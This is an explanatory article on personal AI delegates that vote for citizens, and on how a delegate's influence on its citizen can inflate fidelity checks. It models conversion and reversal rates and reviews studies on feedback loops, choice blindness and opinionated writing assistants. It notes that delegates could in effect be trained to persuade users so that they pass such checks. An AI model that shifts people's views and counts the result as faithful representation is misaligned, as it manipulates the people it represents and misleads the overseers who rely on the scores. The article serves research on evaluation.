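# Personal AI Delegates and the Views of the People They Represent: Telling Genuine from Induced Agreement

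## What is a personal AI delegate, and how is its fidelity checked?

A personal AI delegate is a language-model system that uses a stored record of one person's views to vote or speak for that person. The citizen is the person represented, and the profile is the stored record. Researchers also call such systems digital twins, AI representatives or pluralistic agents. In 2018, before language models made the idea workable, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed an "augmented democracy" in which software agents take part in politics for individual people. As Gudiño-Rosero (2026) explains in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, parties offer policies in bundles because few voters have time to judge each one, and an agent that did the reading could let people choose policy by policy. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen a delegate that votes on legislation.

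A delegate is useful to the extent that it votes as the citizen would have voted. A fidelity check tests this by comparing the delegate's vote with the citizen's own answer to the same question. But the citizen may have seen the delegate's vote, and the reasons for it, before answering, which is called exposure. A match could then be genuine agreement, where the citizen would have held the view anyway, or induced agreement, which exists only because of the exposure. "Genuine" refers only to the cause of the agreement, since a citizen can also have excellent reasons for a view that came from the delegate. No published experiment appears to isolate a delegate's effect on the citizen it represents, so the evidence on how large that effect might be comes from similar settings.

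Working delegates are mostly research projects so far, though many voters already ask general chatbots for advice. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that before the British local elections of May 2026, one in seven voters were open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to use one for the parliamentary election of October 2025. Brazil's electoral tribunal banned chatbot voting advice altogether in March 2026. In all these cases the voter still casts the ballot. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes that for company meetings, an AI representative would instead cast the shareholder's vote, report it with reasons and take corrections. This design has no record of use.

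### The working cycle

The fullest working example is Habermolt, a public website where delegates deliberate for their users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports 159 delegates, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions on the site by May 2026.

The cycle starts with an interview, in which the delegate questions the user in a chat. The model selects which parts of the answers to record in a free-text memory (in this case, the profile), which the delegate uses for every later topic.

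The delegate then takes part in deliberations on new questions without the user, who may not know that these deliberations exist. On a schedule the user sets, it goes through the open deliberations and joins those for which the model rates its memory of the user as sufficient. It writes a short opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements that other delegates have proposed as a possible common position. The site combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head comparisons, and displays the winning statement as the group's consensus.

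The user then gets a weekly email about the delegate's recent actions. A language model compares each action with the stored memory and scores the risk that it misrepresents the user. The riskiest action goes at the top of the email, with a link to a page where the user can edit the opinion, have it rewritten or withdraw it. The model has little to base a score on when the memory doesn't cover a topic, which is when a warning would be most useful. Few users ever make a correction. A correction usually changes the memory too, so it affects later votes, but it doesn't change opinions the delegate has already given on similar questions.

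Suppose a citizen named Ana has a delegate of this kind. In her interview, she talked about her daughter's school, wanting teachers to keep her informed, and her distrust of technology companies. Some weeks later, a public consultation opens on a proposed rule that would require AI tutors to tell parents what pupils confide. Ana has never considered the question. Her delegate votes yes and gives the reason that parents cannot help with problems they do not know about. Ana reads the vote and the reason that evening, finds them sensible, and corrects nothing. A week later, the organisers ask how she would vote herself, and she says yes.

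Ana's profile did not settle whether she would support the rule. A parent who wants to hear from teachers may still think that a child who cannot confide in a tutor will confide in nobody, and distrust of technology companies could be a reason to support the rule or to oppose it. The answer therefore depended on something other than her recorded views. Her later yes gives no evidence of whether she would have reached it on her own.

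The interview can also shape an opinion before any vote. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, illustrate this with a ban on social media for under-15s. A parent leans towards the ban when asked how worried they are about children's mental health online, and against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The example comes with no measurements, but it shows how much can depend on a few questions, and interviews are often short. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) used a three-question interview for their delegates. Their instructions forbid the delegate to attribute to people a view they did not express, but allow it to say what it thinks they would want, as in Ana's vote.

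### What fills the gaps in a profile

One candidate is the model's own prior, the position it tends to produce on a topic regardless of the user. If the prior strongly shapes what delegates write, delegates of different people should express similar opinions, and Low and colleagues looked for this similarity on Habermolt. They turned each opinion into a vector that represents its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity between opinions in the same deliberation, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Opinions that delegates wrote from memory, without consulting the user, had a mean similarity of 0.745 (766 opinions), compared with 0.649 (33 opinions) for those written after an interview on the topic.

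Some users run their delegates on their own software, presumably with a wider range of models, and the opinions from these delegates were just as similar to one another, at 0.747. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is", although all but one of the delegates had a substantial memory to draw on. Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinct either, since the correlation between a profile's length and the resulting opinion's similarity to its neighbours was slightly positive, at 0.15.

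Low and colleagues take this as a hint that the delegate's opinions reflect the model's prior rather than what the delegate knows about its user. A hint is about as much as the evidence supports, because thirty-three opinions are few and people who ask for an interview on a topic may well hold sharper views on it than people who leave the matter to a schedule. Low and colleagues argue, however, that the mix of users could not explain a marked gap on its own. More varied opinions are also not necessarily more accurate, since a diverse set could still misrepresent every user.

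A much smaller study compared delegates with their own citizens and found a similar pattern. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had 12 people in the United Kingdom help design delegates for questions about household energy, then put new scenarios to the people and their delegates separately. The people sometimes chose "neither", but the delegates never did. One scenario concerned slower charging for electric cars when renewable power runs short, which the interviews had not covered. Whenever a delegate and its citizen took opposite sides on this scenario, the delegate was for the proposal and the citizen against it. This is close to Ana's situation, where the question is new and her profile contains nothing about it. Twelve people are too few to show how common the pattern is, but errors that lean one way matter because they add up in a large vote, whereas many random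 errors would cancel out.

Fell also noticed that the delegates did best on questions where the people largely agreed with one another. Whose profile a delegate had mattered least on those questions, which affects how any accuracy figure should be interpreted.

### What the vote is compared with

*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) observes that most studies score an AI representative against what people say they want and treat those answers as the truth. The paper argues for also considering trustees, representatives that serve a person's interests even when these differ from the person's stated preferences. A trustee would fail some fidelity checks by design. For a delegate meant to vote as the citizen would, the citizen's answer is still the natural standard, but it is hard to get an answer reliable enough to use.

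*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a 2026 exercise in a Stanford business school class whose teachers included Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew. Before the session, thirty undergraduates voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals. The teachers told them only that they were collecting preferences and did not mention the later test. In class, each student talked with a delegate about how they would want to vote. The software saved the student's answers in a file and added it to the instructions of the underlying model, Claude Haiku 4.5, without retraining the model. The delegates then voted on the original ten proposals and matched their students' votes 62% of the time on average, compared with about 50% expected from coin tosses.

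Two delegates matched their students on all ten votes. One student had told her delegate to ask the questions it expected her to find hardest, and the other had told his to challenge his replies. The teachers put the odds of two such scores by coin-tossing at about 1 in 4,600, but coin-tossing is an easy baseline to beat. If every delegate had matched at the class average of 62%, independently on each vote, two or more of the thirty would get perfect scores about one time in forty. The result justifies only another trial of the two interview techniques, which the teachers also say is needed.

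The students voted before the delegates existed, so no delegate could have shaped the answers used for scoring. But the training sessions may well have shaped what students thought afterwards. One delegate told its student that he wanted transparency, not restrictions. He had never stated this principle, but he accepted it as exactly right. The teachers write that they were unsure what they thought on many issues. Claude sometimes helped by putting into words a principle that then felt right, but at other times it felt "like we were letting Claude do the thinking for us".

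How good is 62%? That depends on how often the students would have matched themselves. People asked the same question twice do not always give the same answer, and a delegate can hardly be expected to predict someone better than they repeat themselves. Many researchers therefore divide one rate by the other:

normalised accuracy = (share of the delegate's answers that match the citizen's first answers) ÷ (share of the citizen's second answers that match the first)

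If Ana repeats 80% of her answers when asked again and her delegate matches 60% of her answers, the delegate's normalised accuracy is 75% (60/80). Joon Sung Park and colleagues popularised this benchmark in 2024 with simulations of 1,000 people, which they built from long interviews and scored against the participants' own consistency. The Stanford class did not have students vote a second time, so its 62% cannot be normalised this way.

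The correction is fair for questions on which people have views, but it works badly for questions like Ana's. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions she has never considered, she repeats her own answer only 55% of the time. A delegate that tossed a coin would match 50% of her first answers and earn a normalised accuracy of 91% (50/55). The benchmark therefore inflates scores most on questions where the citizen has no settled view, which are also the questions where a delegate can most easily supply one.

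Later tests have also compared simulated people with their originals on much more than survey answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers tasks ranging from preferences about hiring algorithms to creativity. On one creativity test, the twins' scores varied less than those of the people they represented. The twins also scored higher, which is an error because a twin is meant to match the original.

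A delegate can also score well from a description of what kind of person the citizen is. Gudiño-Rosero, in work first published with Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo in 2024, used 8,719 choices by 267 Brazilian volunteers between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. He trained six language models on data from half of the volunteers and had them predict the other half's choices from their age, sex, education, location and politics. The best model was right 76.68% of the time. The models usually beat a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wingers always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. They also got between 65% and 77% of choices right when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the bundle rule makes no prediction. All six were more accurate for liberals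 than for conservatives or centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without.

These models are old, and choosing between two policies is a different task from voting on a shareholder proposal, so the 77% is not comparable with Stanford's 62%. But the models predicted people's choices without having seen any choices those people had made. A delegate could therefore score in the seventies while knowing only a few census facts about its citizen and their party leaning. Measuring what the profile contributes would require comparing the delegate's score with that of a second delegate given only those facts.

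The easiest check is to ask citizens whether their delegate represented them well, and they tend to rate it favorably. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, 746 people helped divide a budget between AI safety priorities and generally agreed that their delegate had represented them accurately. Ten of Fell's 12 participants strongly agreed that theirs did a good job, but the separate comparison of answers gave mixed results, from nearly complete disagreement on direction for some participants to full agreement for others. This discrepancy may be partly because the participants changed their views. One man who had opposed automated control of his appliances read his delegate's response and concluded that his real objection was to control by a third party.

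Fell does not treat the later survey answers as the truth either. One participant had rejected discounted energy tariffs for poorer households, and the delegate's description was amended to say so. When the survey included a related proposal, the delegate opposed it but the participant was neutral. It is hard to say whether the delegate's answer or the participant's own survey answer better reflected the participant's view.

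Anthis and colleagues come nearest to measuring such movement in a delegate system. They asked people to divide the budget before and after each process. The division changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points when a delegate spoke for them and 15.4 when they joined the discussion themselves. Neither figure measures whether people moved towards their delegate. Some of the change may also be the ordinary inconsistency that a self-consistency test measures, since the study had no group that answered twice without taking part in either process. Low and colleagues leave the cause of such changes open for Habermolt too, where users could change their minds because of the deliberation, something they read elsewhere or the passage of time. A fidelity check that relies on answers given after exposure to the delegate has the same uncertainty, and its score can be too high if people have moved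 towards the delegate.

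## How can a delegate's influence inflate its own fidelity score?

When the organisers compare Ana's yes with her delegate's vote, they find a match. That match can affect what the delegate does next, so a single guess can start a loop:

1. The delegate takes a position on a question that the profile does not settle.
2. The citizen sees the position and the reasons for it.
3. Some citizens who would have disagreed adopt the position.
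4. A fidelity check finds that the citizen and the delegate agree.
5. The agreement enters the profile as the citizen's own view, and the citizen or the organisers trust the delegate with more questions.

Suppose a second consultation asks whether AI companion apps should also report to parents. Ana's profile now contains a yes on AI tutors, which looks like good evidence for another yes, but nothing in the profile shows that the first yes came from the delegate. Habermolt has a related gap. Low and colleagues point out that when a user edits an opinion, the edit doesn't show whether the delegate misrepresented the user or the user changed their mind. They suggest asking users which it was, but Ana made no edit, so nothing would prompt the platform to ask her. A fuller memory could also lead a Habermolt delegate to act more often, since it acts only when the model rates its memory as sufficient.

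### Checking a guess with the user

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders warn of such a loop in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book on AI and democracy. They argue that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, so the preferences don't already exist for an AI to discover. They say people who come to believe "the AI's version of our preferences" could lose their own convictions, and that this could create feedback loops of the kind that push people towards extreme views.

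The same essay proposes a way to keep a proxy accurate. The proxy guesses how the person would respond to a new policy question, then asks them whether the guess is right. Their answers improve the proxy's estimate of how often it should consult them and give them a better idea of how reliable it is.

This works well if the person answers before seeing the guess. Schneier and Sanders do not specify the order, and the easiest way to build such a check is to show the guess and ask whether it is right. A person with no settled view may then accept a plausible answer they would not have given on their own. The software will consult them less often and they will trust it more, although the check justifies neither change.

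Something close to this happened in Fell's interviews about household energy. Participants responded to three scenarios aloud and then read their delegate's answers. If the two differed a lot, the software revised the delegate's description using the participant's comments and ran the test again. One participant wanted discounted tariffs for poorer households to depend on the time of day, partly because this might discourage people from watching television all day. The delegate gave a different answer, which mentioned that some households would find it hard to shift their electricity use. The participant accepted the point and said the delegate had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

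Fell concludes that a delegate and a person can come to agree because the delegate changes its position, because the person changes theirs or accepts the delegate's, or because both happen. Among other safeguards, he suggests restricting delegates to actions for which they have demonstrated good alignment. That safeguard would be weak if the demonstration relied on answers people gave after reading the delegate's answers.

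### The effect of one exposure

A small model shows how far exposure could raise a score. It uses three quantities:

- Blind fidelity (f) is the share of questions on which the delegate's vote matches the answer the citizen gives without exposure.
- The conversion rate (c) is the share of disagreeing citizens who agree with the delegate after exposure.
- The reversal rate (d) is the share of agreeing citizens who disagree with the delegate after exposure.

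Before exposure, a share f of citizens agree with the delegate on a typical question, and a share 1 − d of them still agree afterwards. The remaining 1 − f disagree at first, and a share c of them come to agree. Agreement after exposure, A, is the sum of the two groups:

A = f(1 − d) + (1 − f)c

Take f = 0.62, the average match in the Stanford class, where the students voted before their delegates existed. Let c = 0.30 and d = 0.05. These two rates are only illustrative, and the evidence on realistic values comes from persuasion research that later sections discuss. Then:

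A = 0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.30 = 0.589 + 0.114 = 0.703

Exposure has raised the score by 0.083, and about one match in six (0.114 out of 0.703) is induced agreement. At the same rates, a delegate that matches its citizens only by chance (f = 0.50) would score 0.625 after exposure, slightly above the better delegate's blind score of 0.62. An organiser who tested the better delegate blind and the other after exposure could therefore choose the worse one.

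The inflated score matters most when a delegate starts to vote without consulting anyone. Suppose the organisers allow this for any delegate that scores at least 0.70. The delegate with f = 0.62 now qualifies because of its inflated score. If it casts 1,000 votes on similar questions, about 380 would differ from what the citizens would have chosen, compared with the roughly 297 predicted from its score.

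Rearranging the formula shows what exposure does to comparisons between delegates:

A = c + (1 − c − d)f

With the illustrative rates, each point of difference in blind fidelity becomes 0.65 of a point after exposure. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 7.8, but the better delegate still scores higher. This ranking assumes that the two delegates are equally persuasive. If the chance-level delegate converted half of those who disagreed with it, it would score 0.725, above the better delegate's 0.703. Developers who trained delegates to do well on such a check could therefore end up training them to persuade.

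Exposure can also lower a score. It raises agreement only if conversions outnumber reversals, that is, if (1 − f)c is greater than fd. With the illustrative rates, this holds for any delegate with a blind fidelity below 0.857. A delegate that started at 0.95 would fall to about 0.918, because so few citizens disagree with it at the start that reversals outnumber conversions. People also move in both directions with ordinary chatbots. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that people switched to the AI's opposing stance in 21.0% of cases and moved away from the AI's stance in 19.3%. These are shares of all cases, so they cannot serve as values of c and d.

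### Repeated exposure to the same position

A citizen may meet the same position many times, for example in a notification, a weekly email and a summary of the result. Let a(t) be the share of citizens who agree with the delegate after t exposures, starting from a(0) = f. If every exposure works like the first one, then:

a(t+1) = a(t)(1 − d) + (1 − a(t))c = a(t)(1 − c − d) + c

Agreement stops changing when the citizens who convert are exactly as many as those who reverse, so that (1 − a)c = ad. Solving for a gives:

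a = c/(c + d) = 0.30/0.35 = 0.857

The starting fidelity f does not appear in this limit. The table follows three delegates at the illustrative rates.

| Exposures | Blind fidelity 0.50 | Blind fidelity 0.62 | Blind fidelity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.703 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.757 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 0.759 | 0.792 | 0.883 |
| 5 | 0.816 | 0.830 | 0.868 |
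| Limit | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 |

After five exposures, the 12-point gap between the first two delegates has shrunk to 1.4 points, which a check with a few hundred citizens could easily miss. Even the excellent delegate scores almost the same as the one that began by tossing a coin. By then a high score reflects the balance between conversion and reversal, and is almost no evidence of how well the delegate knew its citizens at the start.

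The limit depends on the ratio of c to d, not their size. If only 6% of disagreeing citizens convert at each exposure and 1% of agreeing citizens reverse, the score still tends to 0.857, but more slowly. A gap between two delegates' scores then takes nearly ten exposures to halve, compared with fewer than two at the higher rates. Weak influence could therefore have the same final effect as strong influence if people keep seeing the same position, although few real questions would come up that often.

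The calculation assumes that c and d stay constant and apply equally to everyone. The citizens who are easiest to persuade will probably convert first, leaving a more stubborn group behind. Suppose nobody reverses, so d = 0. With a constant conversion rate, everyone eventually agrees and every delegate scores 1. If half of the citizens who initially disagree never change their minds, the delegate that started at 0.62 stops at 0.81 and the one that started at 0.50 stops at 0.75. Both scores are still inflated, but the better delegate keeps half of its lead. Conversion may also slow because the reasons are no longer new, or citizens may drift back to their earlier views between exposures. Either would make the inflation smaller than in the table.

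The other assumption is that the delegate never changes its position. A delegate that switches its vote after a correction will agree with its citizen more often because it has learned from the correction, as intended. If both change their positions, they can swap places. Ana might switch to yes just as her delegate, having stored her earlier no, switches to no. A new underlying model could also change the delegate's position, and citizens who had adopted the old position would then count as mismatches.

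### What a single score cannot reveal

An organiser who knows only A has one equation with three unknowns, so different delegates can have the same score. A score of 0.703 fits the delegate in the example, but it also fits a delegate with a blind fidelity of 0.703 and no influence on anyone. It fits a coin-tossing delegate that converts 45.6% of those who disagree and loses 5% of those who agree, and a delegate with a blind fidelity of 0.74 that converts nobody and loses 5% of those who agree. Of the four, the delegate with a blind fidelity of 0.74 represents people best, while the coin-tossing delegate doesn't represent them at all.

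Checking more citizens would not separate the three quantities, since it would only measure the same 0.703 more precisely. Repeated checks on one question could separate them in theory, because the speed at which the score approaches its limit depends on c and d. But the rates would have to be constant, and the changes between checks would have to be large enough to stand out from chance variation. With 200 citizens, chance would typically shift the change from one check to the next by about 2.5 points, and the changes in the example are only 5.4 points at the second check and 3.5 at the third.

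An answer given before exposure would give f directly, as long as the delegate never saw it. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, the budgets people drew up before each process would have been a useful baseline, but the prompt for the delegate's interview included them. Comparing the delegate's position with the earlier budget would therefore partly test whether the delegate could repeat what it had just read.

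### Experiments on human–AI feedback

The model assumes conversion and treats each question separately. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how influence builds up over many questions. In their main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, with each set shown for half a second, and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements, and it classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

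They found that the network exaggerated the bias because the human judgements were noisy. A network trained on accurate labels with a 3% tilt towards "more sad" reproduced the 3%. When they combined the same tilt with otherwise random labels, the network answered "more sad" every time, since the tilt was the only pattern it could learn. A language model does not learn a citizen's profile in this way, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows how a system can turn a slight tendency into a strong one when it has little other information.

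Next, 50 new people did the task, first alone and then with the network. Alone, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time on average. In each of the next 300 rounds, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of the rounds in which the network disagreed and in 0.3% of those in which it agreed. In a separate test without a partner, people changed about 4% of their answers. An agreeing partner therefore made people less likely to change their answers. Similarly, a citizen whose delegate agrees with them could keep an answer they would otherwise have changed, and it would still count as a match.

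The first answers in each round matter more for fidelity checks, because people gave them before seeing what the network had chosen. These answers also became more biased, with the share that were "more sad" rising from 50.7% in the first block of rounds to 61.4% in the last. People had picked up the network's tendency and applied it to faces before seeing its judgement of them.

If citizens learn from their delegates in this way, asking for their answers before they see the vote does not fully protect the score from their delegates' influence. After reading a year of explanations that favour disclosure to parents, Ana might favour disclosure on a new question before her delegate has voted. A check would count her agreement with the delegate as blind fidelity, although she might have answered differently if she had never had a delegate.

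Glickman and Sharot also tested whether the source of the answers mattered. When people saw other people's judgements instead of the network's, they changed 11.3% of the answers that their partner disagreed with, and their own judgements did not grow more biased. The label alone raised this share to 31.8% when people believed that the human judgements came from an AI, almost as high as with the real network. When they believed that the network was a person, they changed 16.8%. Bias still grew over time in both mislabelled conditions, though less than with a network that people knew to be an AI. The experiment did not test a source labelled as the citizen's own representative, which is how a delegate is presented.

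People were also poor judges of how much an algorithm had influenced them. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, with help from several simple algorithms. One algorithm overestimated the percentage by about 25 points. After working with it, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, up from 0.6 at the start. Influence can also help people, as an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms influenced people equally by Glickman and Sharot's measures, but people reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking citizens whether their delegate changed their minds may therefore miss much of its influence.

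Unlike a question about AI tutors, the tasks with faces and dots had correct answers. Glickman and Sharot also did not test how long the learned bias lasts. They describe a feedback loop, but the face experiment completed only one round of it, because they did not train another network on the second group's more biased judgements. The idea that the bias would keep growing over further rounds is therefore an inference.

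*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when the judgements do go back into the system. Many users share one language model, which learns from their beliefs and repeats them. The users treat its output as independent evidence, so they count their own beliefs twice. Ana would make this mistake if her delegate justified a later vote by citing her support for telling parents, and she took that as confirmation of a view the delegate had given her.

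In the paper's mathematical model, each user makes noisy observations of an unknown quantity and combines them with the AI's current estimate, while the AI combines the users' estimates. Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equally trustworthy as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the participants become ever more certain of a false value, because each round of exchange amplifies their confidence. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1.

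For one citizen and one delegate, N is 2 and the condition becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so at least one of them would have to trust the other's belief more than its own. This is plausible, because the delegate's job is to defer to the citizen. If the delegate gave the citizen's statements a weight of 5, the citizen would only need to give the delegate's a weight above 0.2. Qiu and colleagues expect that personalised models would turn a collective echo chamber into small individual ones. However, their proof concerns a fixed fact that all participants can observe for themselves. A delegate cannot independently observe what its citizen thinks, and on a new question the citizen may have no view for either of them to discover.

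Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 agents, all played by a small language model, held opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had read all their opinions and returned a summary. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the agents followed instructions about how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows what such trust could lead to but doesn't measure how much people would trust such an authority.

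Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed a year of conversations from a website that gave 167,062 people access to ChatGPT, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. If models trained on newer human data narrow what people write about, this variety should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. On their main measure, it did at all three version changes they could test, but some alternative measures showed no clear effect for one version. Over the whole year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Among the most active users, the effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

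Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The data also show only which concepts people wrote about, and people who write about the same concepts can still disagree with the model and with one another. They propose randomised experiments to establish cause and effect, for example using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users.

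## Do people adopt a position that was voiced in their name?

Ana may come to support the rule on AI tutors even if no argument persuades her. Her delegate voted yes in her name, and she may start to think of that vote as her own. Psychologists have three long-standing explanations of why people's views follow their own words and actions. Each requires a different kind of act by the person.

According to self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem developed around 1970, people often infer what they think from what they have done, much as an observer would. Someone who finds a yes beside her name on an old survey concludes that she must be in favour. Cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's term from the 1950s, is the discomfort people feel when they have acted against their own views. They cannot undo the action, so they may change the view. Saying-is-believing is the tendency to believe a position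 more after putting it into words for someone else. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) recounts a related experiment from 1954, in which people who argued for an estimate, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years, were more likely to adopt it than people who did not.

Ana neither wrote nor approved the delegate's statement, so none of these explanations fits her directly. Self-perception could still apply if she inferred her view from something she did do, such as leaving the vote uncorrected. Dissonance would require her to feel responsible for the vote, which she might, since she set up the delegate. But she could also relieve the discomfort by deciding that the delegate misrepresented her. Saying-is-believing would apply only once she speaks, for example when her sister asks why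 she voted for the rule and she explains it.

Ana may also treat the delegate's vote as information about what she thinks, because she believes that it knows her. This explanation is simpler, since it doesn't require her to feel discomfort or say anything. Treating the vote this way is reasonable on questions that her profile covers well, but the vote on AI tutors contains very little information about her.

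### Survey answers that people never gave

People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that a choice presented as theirs is not the one they made. They often then defend the choice they didn't make. A group at Lund University in Sweden first demonstrated this in 2005 with choices between photographs of faces, and later studied it with moral and political opinions.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people in a park and gave them a clipboard survey about either moral principles or current moral issues. When people turned the pages, a slip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered reversed versions of some statements next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of emails should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then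 asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, including two reversed ones.

Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, including those they only said afterwards had felt wrong, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Independent raters who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions missed fewer reversals, but they still missed almost a third when their original answer was at the end of the scale.

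*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) tested whether altering people's survey answers could change how they meant to vote during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Participants rated 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly prepared answers favouring the other side and stuck them over the originals, altering 6.8 answers per person on average. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers with them, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp.

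Their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 points towards that total on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points in a control group whose answers were not altered. One in ten switched from one coalition to the other. A delegate's record could have a similar effect, because a citizen who accepts several positions as her own may infer from them what kind of voter she is.

The experimenters in both studies revealed the trick straight away, so neither study shows whether the new views lasted. Strandberg and colleagues tested whether such changes last in two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, most of them young adults. Participants rated 12 policy statements on a tablet, which then displayed four of their answers again. The software had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale. Participants read each of the four statements aloud and said whether they agreed with it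 according to the displayed answer, and half of them also had to explain why. They could press a button to change the answer at any time. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

Participants accepted about half of the altered answers (52% in the first experiment and 50% in the second). The table gives the share of later ratings that were on the opposite side of the scale from the participant's original answer. The last row combines the accepted and corrected answers in proportion to their numbers.

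| Answers | Exp. 1, minutes later | Exp. 1, a week later | Exp. 2, minutes later | Exp. 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| All altered | 43% | 26% | 36% | 27% |

The accepted answers show the most striking change, but they overstate the effect of the alteration. People were less confident about these answers from the start (56 out of 100, against 70 for the answers they corrected in the first experiment), so the answers might have changed more anyway. Because the software chose at random which answers to alter, the fair comparison is between all altered answers and the unaltered ones. By that measure, a false attribution moved an extra 10% to 14% of answers across the midpoint a week later.

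These figures also give rough estimates of the conversion rate (c) and the reversal rate (d). An altered answer is like a delegate's vote against its citizen's view, which gives a c of 0.26 or 0.27 after a week. An unaltered answer is like a vote that matches the citizen's view, which gives a d of 0.12 or 0.17. A delegate with a blind fidelity of 0.62 would then score 0.64 or 0.62 a week after exposure, compared with 0.71 or 0.68 after a few minutes.

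The delegate's score after a week understates the remaining influence. If people had changed sides at the ordinary rate of 12% or 17% regardless of what they had seen, the delegate would have scored only 0.59 or 0.58, because inconsistent answers pull any score towards one half. Influence can therefore offset inconsistency, leaving a score that looks unchanged even though some of the matches exist only because of exposure.

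Asking people to explain an altered answer had mixed effects. In the pooled data, accepting an altered answer without giving reasons moved later ratings about 17 points further toward the altered position than correcting it did, and giving reasons added almost 10 more. People who had to explain their answers also corrected somewhat more of the alterations, although that difference could be due to chance. Across all altered answers, the groups with and without explanations did not clearly differ. Among people who accepted an altered answer, longer explanations did not clearly go with larger shifts. Among people who corrected it, those who spent longer on it before moving on ended up closer to the altered position. Asking Ana to justify her delegate's vote might therefore help her notice that she disagrees, but if she does not notice, it might strengthen the position.

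Results from other countries are less uniform. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) used the method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they had not detected the change, so they may have partly registered the mismatch. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily". The paper attributes this to self-perception, with participants inferring reasons from their own survey responses.

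### Opinions picked up while writing

Choice blindness depends on deceiving people about their earlier choices, but AI writing assistants can influence people who know where the words come from. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others used an assistant based on GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side and suggested how to continue whenever they paused. According to Waldron's (2023) summary, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting the assistant's side, and significantly more likely to say in a later survey that they held that view.

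Jakesch and colleagues tested a single topic, chosen partly because few people have entrenched views on it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, extended the work in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, on topics that included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the shift was almost half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or about an eighth of the full range, compared with people who had no biased assistant. This average doesn't show how many people changed sides, since it could come from many people becoming slightly less sure or from a few switching positions.

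Science News also reports that the shift occurred even among people who accepted none of the suggested text. The suggestions had more influence when people wrote with the assistant than when they saw the same suggestions as static text. Ana's situation is closer to the static version, since she reads a finished statement. Editing a delegate's opinion, as Habermolt allows, is closer to writing with an assistant.

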